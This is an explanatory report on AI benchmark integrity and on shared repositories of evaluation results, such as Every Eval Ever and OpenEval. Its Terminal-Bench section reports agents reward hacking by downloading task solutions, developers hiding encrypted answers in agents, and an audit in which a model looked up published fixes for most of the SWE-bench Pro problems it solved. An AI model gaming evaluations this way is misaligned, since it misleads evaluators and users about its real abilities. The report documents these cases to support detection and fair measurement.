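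Repeated attempts are necessary because agents' results vary so much. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single attempt per problem could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which attempt was counted. Even five attempts are too few to separate the best entries on a nearly saturated test. In September 2026, Harbor listed the top four scores on version 2.1 as 87.4%, 87.0%, 86.7% and 86.7%, each with an interval of at least 1.4 points either way.

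The maintainers tightened the rules for version 2.0 after users found entries that had broken them. Terminal-Bench now requires a full log of the agent's actions for every successful attempt. An AI judge checks these logs for reward hacking, which means passing a task through a loophole, most often by finding the solution online. An attempt found to involve reward hacking scores zero, though the developer can challenge the decision.

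Cheating by the developer has a harsher penalty. If someone alters the benchmark to help an agent, or gives the agent information about particular tasks, the maintainers remove the whole entry. They run automated checks for altered settings, but also depend on users to notice what the checks miss.

Several cases show what they are up against:

- One developer gave its agent 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks allowed five. This lengthened the limit for 75 of the 80 tasks and shortened it for three. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) treated this as an honest mistake and replaced the score with a footnote. The developer reran the agent with the correct limits and returned to first place.
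- The same developer also hid encrypted solutions in its agent's program. The maintainers removed the agent from the leaderboard, and the developer apologised publicly.
- A second developer's agent had the folder of tests for each task in its set-up. The developer called this an accident, and the maintainers removed the entry but invited a new one.
- A third developer's agent downloaded solutions from the internet into its own notes. The maintainers changed those attempts to zero and left the rest of the entry standing.

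Downloaded solutions would be easy to spot in the logs. Solutions hidden in an agent's encrypted file would be much harder to detect, because the agent could open the file without leaving an obvious trace. The developer also produces the logs, so they are good evidence against carelessness but weaker evidence against deliberate fraud. Only a rerun by someone else would settle a serious doubt, and in 2025 the maintainers planned to offer this as an optional check.

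In 2025, the instructions in SWE-bench's public submissions repository required similar evidence: the proposed code change for each problem, the test logs, and a record of how the system reached its answers. Code changes are small text files, so outsiders can easily store and retest them. The records also covered failed problems, which can't inflate a score but can help maintainers find faulty tests. A separate check mark showed that the maintainers had accessed a system and reproduced its results.

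An audit of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, shows that a model can submit a correct code change without working out the fix itself. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the published fix in 63% of the problems it solved. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

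Terminal-Bench 3.0 nevertheless gives agents internet access, because they normally have it in real work. It instructs them not to look for solutions to the task, which the maintainers call surprisingly effective. An agent may still disobey, though, and Cursor's result is a good reason to keep reading the logs.

### Tasks from companies with a stake in the scores

The sponsors of version 3.0 included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as well as Scale AI, Snorkel AI and other companies that sell training data. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute supported the leaderboard runs for version 4.0.

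Scale AI also wrote more of the launch tasks than any other organisation, according to Romero Calvo and colleagues. Their article ends by offering sample tasks to people who train or evaluate agents. The company therefore gains from a benchmark that makes its kind of data look valuable. If a laboratory buys similar tasks and trains on them, its model may also do better on the benchmark without having seen any test items.

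The credit system adds a smaller incentive. Version 1.0 offered two points for each accepted task and co-authorship for six points, so three tasks were enough. Version 3.0 acknowledges anyone with one accepted task, but lists contributors, including companies, by how many tasks they wrote. This favours organisations that can pay people to write many tasks.

The main safeguard is openness. Company tasks have to pass the same review as everyone else's, and the discussions of faults and repairs are public. Terminal-Bench-Science, a sister benchmark of 70 tasks from researchers' own work, goes further with a promise that scientists, not model developers or data vendors, set the standard. The main benchmark has no such promise, but its stored results for each task let anyone who knows which organisation wrote which tasks recalculate the scores without one company's tasks and see whether the ranking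 changes.

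## Every Eval Ever: collecting results produced by others

Every Eval Ever, a public repository launched in February 2026, collects results that others have already produced and stores them in one format. The results come from research papers, leaderboards and harness logs, and include the scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Terminal-Bench's maintainers set the rules for every run on their leaderboard, but Every Eval Ever doesn't run tests or set rules for them. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers at universities and companies, maintains the repository. The idea came out of a 2024 workshop, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

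### One record, part by part

A record is a JSON file about one evaluation of one model. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reproduce a real one, in which the company Writer tested the open model Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA-Diamond. The format has five parts:

- The source. Writer ran the test with version 0.3.0 of its own harness, called wasp. Because Writer didn't develop the model, the record has the label "third party".
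- The model and the access route, which is either a company's online service or software on the tester's own machines. Writer used SGLang, a program for running open models.
- The settings, such as the temperature and the limit on the length of answers.
- The result and how to read it. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.8434 for accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.
- An optional second file with instance-level data, which can include the prompt, output and score for each item.

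The record includes the direction of the scale because a score of 0.31 would be poor on a coding test but could be good on a test of toxic language. It also names the copy of the questions that Writer used, which was not the original upload. The recorded score equals 167 out of 198, which is consistent with a single attempt at each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions.

Every run gets its own random identifier, so two runs with the same settings stay separate, as do two results that contradict each other.

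### Converters and format checks

The project supplies converters for the logs of three harnesses: HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect. Contributors have written others for public leaderboards. HELM spreads the details of one run over as many as five files, so its converter takes the prompts from one file and the score for each item from another. It also sometimes has to guess which company hosted the model.

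The contributor then opens a pull request. Software checks that all required fields and companion files are present and that the fields contain the right type of data. It warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them. A maintainer reviews the submission before it enters the repository.

Nobody repeats the test, so a record can be valid and still be wrong. If a contributor types 0.97 instead of 0.79, the file passes because it has a number in the right place. A converter can also introduce an error. When the LM Evaluation Harness converter finds no numerical score for an item, it records a zero and marks the answer as incorrect, and the file is still valid.

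Contributors can also fill in the same field in different ways. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* lists 79 open comments on the format as of July 2026. One unresolved problem concerns sites such as LLM Stats, which republish scores from elsewhere. If such a site copies a developer's own score, the record should label it as the developer's, but a contributor who looks only at the site could label it "third party".

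### Corrections and retractions

The contents of an accepted record never change, because someone may already have used them in an analysis. A contributor corrects a mistake by adding a new record, and the old and new records each get a note pointing to the other. A retracted record stays in the repository with a flag and a short reason.

If a model's developer objects to a result, the maintainers mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developer to submit another run. They don't decide which run is right. Batzner and colleagues describe these procedures as a proposal, since no dispute had arisen by June 2026.

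This is fairer than Hugging Face's Community Evals, where a model's author can remove an unwelcome score by closing the pull request. The drawback is that anyone who downloads the whole repository also gets the known errors and has to filter them out.

Contributors can also send their records to Community Evals. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that covers four benchmarks. It checks the model's page for existing scores, flags any that conflict, and opens pull requests only after the contributor confirms. According to the same guide, organisations that submit through their official accounts can get a "verified" checkmark on the coalition's own site. This checkmark confirms who submitted the results, whereas Hugging Face's "verified" label requires the evaluation to be run on Hugging Face's machines.

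### Accepting records with gaps

Every Eval Ever requires very little beyond the source, the model and the score. A contributor who doesn't know the temperature, for example, can leave it out. The requirements are loose because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, looking for the temperature and the limit on answer length, plus three further details for agents. At least one was missing in 96.5% of cases, so a repository that required them all would have kept 1,763 combinations.

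Repeating the lost tests would also cost money. The estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars for the whole collection assumes the prices of Anthropic's mid-range or top models. Batzner and colleagues estimate about $4,100 with a very cheap model and no second model to score the answers, though they consider that unrealistic.

Accepting gaps is the right choice for old results, because nobody can go back and record settings that a tester never wrote down. It is less convincing for new results, because a contributor who fills in an Every Eval Ever form by hand has little reason to look up missing settings. MTEB avoids this problem for versions because its software records them automatically.

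### What the collection contains

The June 2026 paper reports about 229,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. The results come from 31 source formats, but 71% of them are from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Another 12% are from Hugging Face. These 27,444 Hugging Face results are exactly six for each of 4,574 models, which matches the six tests of the retired Open LLM Leaderboard.

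Averaged over the formats, 27% of rows name the inference platform (the company or service that ran the model) and 23% give the temperature. Only about 2% of all rows name the platform, because the average over formats gives a small leaderboard the same weight as alphaXiv's 162,616 results. IBM Research quotes the 2% for platforms next to "less than 25%" for temperature, but these figures can't be compared because the first is a share of all rows and the second is an average over formats.

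IBM Research also blames the gaps on model providers, which is only partly fair. A blank can mean that the tester never published the setting or that the contributor didn't copy it. Reuel and colleagues report that the limits on an agent's run were missing from every agent result. Terminal-Bench does publish its time limits, but the converter for its leaderboard copies only the scores, their standard errors and some details about the agent and model.

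Developers' own results look worse on this measure. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

### One loss, two perplexities

Researchers often use perplexity to check how much damage they do when they compress a model. Llama-2-7B's two scores, 5.47 and 8.79, come from the same total prediction error, or loss. If L is the loss over a text with T tokens and W words, the two tools calculate

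token perplexity = e^(L/T)

word perplexity = e^(L/W)

A text usually has more tokens than words, so the word version is higher. Someone who measured the original model with the first tool and a compressed copy with the second could conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, even if compression had no effect on it.

Word perplexity equals token perplexity raised to the power T/W, where T is the number of tokens and W the number of words, so anyone who knows both counts can convert one into the other. The conversion varies by model because models split text into tokens differently. For OPT-6.7B, Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. The published figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama and 1.05 for OPT. OPT's perplexity is therefore about twice Llama's per token but only 40% higher per word. Every Eval Ever's converter keeps the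 harness's full name for each metric, such as "word_perplexity", so that nobody mixes the metrics by accident.

### Repeating HELM's tests

Batzner and colleagues also used the format to check old results. They ran three small open models on 14 tests from HELM and compared the results with HELM's published records, which gave 42 comparisons. They matched items by a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the prompt and the correct answer, so two items match only if their text is identical.

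This worked for 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three involved Entity-Matching, the task of deciding whether two product descriptions refer to the same product. Both sides had 1,000 examples with the same item numbers, but no examples in common. Matching by number would have compared answers to different questions without any warning. The team traced the difference to a newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, and confirmed this by reproducing each set of examples with the corresponding version.

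The largest disagreement among the matched items was on a reasoning test. HELM had recorded empty answers from the model Pythia, all scored zero, while the new run produced text and a few correct answers. HELM ends an answer at the first line break, and Pythia's answers had begun with one, so HELM had deleted everything. A cutoff rule had also produced false scores of zero for DROP on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

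On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. This test uses a temperature of 1, so answers vary between runs. If a model has a probability p of answering an item correctly, two independent runs get the same score with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If a model had a 4% chance of answering each item correctly, two runs would agree on 92% of items, mostly because both answers were wrong. High agreement therefore does not show that a model is good, and 92% agreement does not necessarily mean the rerun was faulty. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because HELM had stored one answer per prompt and the new run stored five.

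Some smaller mismatches remain unexplained. The common format made all the mismatches easy to find, but the team had to go back to HELM's own files and code to explain the empty answers, because the converted record didn't include the name of the service that had run Pythia.

### Item response theory on three datasets

With instance-level data, researchers can also apply item response theory, the method borrowed from school exams. Batzner and colleagues used its simplest version, in which every item separates models equally sharply, on three datasets:

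| Dataset | Items | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 69 |
| Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game | 63 | 46 |
| JudgeBench, a test of models as scorers | 350 | 55 |

They concluded that Wordle Arena's items are generally harder and vary more in difficulty, and that it will probably keep challenging models for longer than GPQA. The data don't fully support this, because the team fitted each dataset separately, with a different group of models and nothing to link the three scales. The result shows only that Wordle Arena was hard for the 46 models that played it.

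### Evaluation Cards: finding disagreements

Evaluation Cards is a website built on Every Eval Ever's records. It merges different spellings of the same name, adds benchmark descriptions where they exist, and places every score in a hierarchy of up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. A composite is a named collection of benchmarks, and a split is a part of one benchmark, such as the algebra problems in a mathematics test.

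The Every Eval Ever format doesn't distinguish summary scores from benchmark scores. For example, HELM's record for GPT-4o contains scores on five benchmarks and a sixth entry called "Mean score", which is recorded in the same way as the others. Evaluation Cards uses its hierarchy to mark the mean as a summary and leaves it out of averages across the whole collection.

For every result, the site shows whether basic settings are missing, how completely the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other scores for the same model disagree. It flags a disagreement when

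(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the metric) > 0.05

On a percentage scale, this means a gap of more than 5 points. The rule is easy to understand but ignores the number of test items. With 20 items, two changed answers trigger it. With 10,000 items, a 4-point gap goes unflagged, though it is far too large to be due to chance.

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party, so most results can't be checked against another party's. Among 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation, 94 exceeded the threshold. For example, GPT-5's score on MATH-500 was 84.7% according to LLM Stats and 98.9% according to Artificial Analysis.

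The paper's other flagged example is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro in Hugging Face's results and 61.8% in Arcadia Impact's. This gap may not come from a difference in testing. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with between 1 billion and 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

The documentation score is the average over 28 fields, and the median benchmark scored 10.7%, or three fields. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description, which a language model writes from the benchmark's paper and dataset page. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description scored 93% for documentation and the rest 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects descriptions missing from the project, and is weak evidence that developers documented their benchmarks badly.

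Readers can report a wrong number by submitting a form with a source, and the EvalEval Coalition promises in *How to use Evaluation Cards* to version corrections.

### OpenEval: starting from the item

Instance-level data is optional in Every Eval Ever. OpenEval, a separate repository, is organized by item. Each entry contains a question, every stored answer to it and the scores of those answers. OpenEval stores the benchmark's original question separately from the prompt the model received, so a reader can see what the harness changed.

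*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses the collection to look for bad questions. For each item, OpenEval's developers calculated the correlation between the models' scores on that item and their total scores on all the others. This is a simpler measure of what item response theory calls discrimination. The correlation was 0.84 for one MMLU item. For two others it was near zero or negative, which can indicate a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording.

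MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of weak items, though some had passed its expert review. Many of its items were also very easy for the newer models. According to the paper, the difficulty figures for the two benchmarks can't be compared directly, because 66 older models were tested on one and 72 newer models on the other.

In a second analysis, the developers found a subtler fault in bAbI Task 15, an old test of simple deduction. A typical item gives the facts that sheep are afraid of mice and that Jessica is a sheep, and the model must name what a particular animal fears. When the developers grouped items by which models got them right, items with the same answer tended to fall into the same group. One group contained only items with the answer "sheep", and in another, 326 of 329 items had the answer "wolf". Scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animal a model tends to name, a pattern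 that can't be seen in an average score.

Publishing every question and answer could make contamination worse. OpenEval argues that model developers can use the published items to clean their training data, and that maintainers can delay the release or restrict access. Cleaning depends on developers' cooperation, as BIG-bench's canary string did, so a delay is safer for a test that is still in use.

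The other objection is that sharing results takes extra work. Most of the resources in an evaluation go into producing the answers, so converting and uploading them afterwards adds only modestly to the total. Maintaining a shared archive for years is a larger burden, and the paper concedes that this needs a sustained effort from many people.

### Why the counts differ

| Source of the count | Models | Benchmarks | Size |
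|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever, June 2026 paper | 22,235 | 2,273 | about 229,000 results |
| Evaluation Cards, June 2026 paper | 5,816 | 635 | 101,955 results |
| OpenEval, 2026 paper | 444 | not given | over 10.7 million answers to over 160,000 items |
| OpenEval, website | not given | 64 | over 8 million answers to over 225,000 items |

Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from listing the same model under different names. Every Eval Ever's list of its most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Combined, they would rank second instead of seventh and eighth. The list also includes "Human" as a model. The figure of 22,235 is therefore the number of different names, and there are fewer different models.

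Evaluation Cards removes differences in capitals and punctuation in names, and treats dated versions of a model as variants of one entry. In a check of 200 names of each kind, it correctly identified 98.3% of model names but only 77.4% of benchmark names and 86.7% of metric names. Merging two benchmarks by mistake creates a false disagreement, while splitting one benchmark into two hides a real one. Merging names wouldn't by itself reduce the number of results, so Evaluation Cards must also have used fewer records or counted them differently.

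Every Eval Ever's totals keep changing. The paper counted 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, of which 96.5% lacked at least one detail of the set-up. The site's front page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now counts 134,652 combinations and puts that share at 78%. New data or a new definition could explain the drop, so it doesn't prove that testers have become more open.

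OpenEval covers fewer models because it accepts only results that include individual answers. OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* reports more items than the paper but fewer answers, so growth alone can't explain the difference.

### When to average pooled results

Averaging two scores for the same model on the same benchmark makes sense if they come from separate runs with the same items, procedure, model version and scoring rule, because the average is less noisy than either score. LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores shouldn't be averaged, because the harnesses used different scoring rules. Their mean, about 56%, matches neither harness's result. Such results should be shown side by side, each with its source and harness.

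The records also have to come from separate runs. If a developer announces a score and three papers copy it, the repository could contain four records of a single run. Averaging them with one independent result would give the developer's score four-fifths of the weight.

Averaging across benchmarks also requires every model to have results on the same benchmarks, and all scores to be on a common scale where higher is better. Suite averages must be removed first. For example, HELM's record for GPT-4o contains five benchmark scores and their average. Combining all six entries with results from elsewhere would give HELM's benchmarks extra weight.

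Most records lack the settings needed to check these conditions, so listing is the safer default. Instance-level data can sometimes make a comparison possible. A researcher can use the hashes to find the items two runs share and apply the same scorer to both sets of answers, but this can't correct for a difference in temperature or answer length.

Even results from one source under matching conditions can be worth keeping apart. Batzner and colleagues include results on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research:

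| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% | 46.7% |

The mean puts Claude Code 13 points ahead, but someone using Opus 4.1 would have done better with CORE-Agent.
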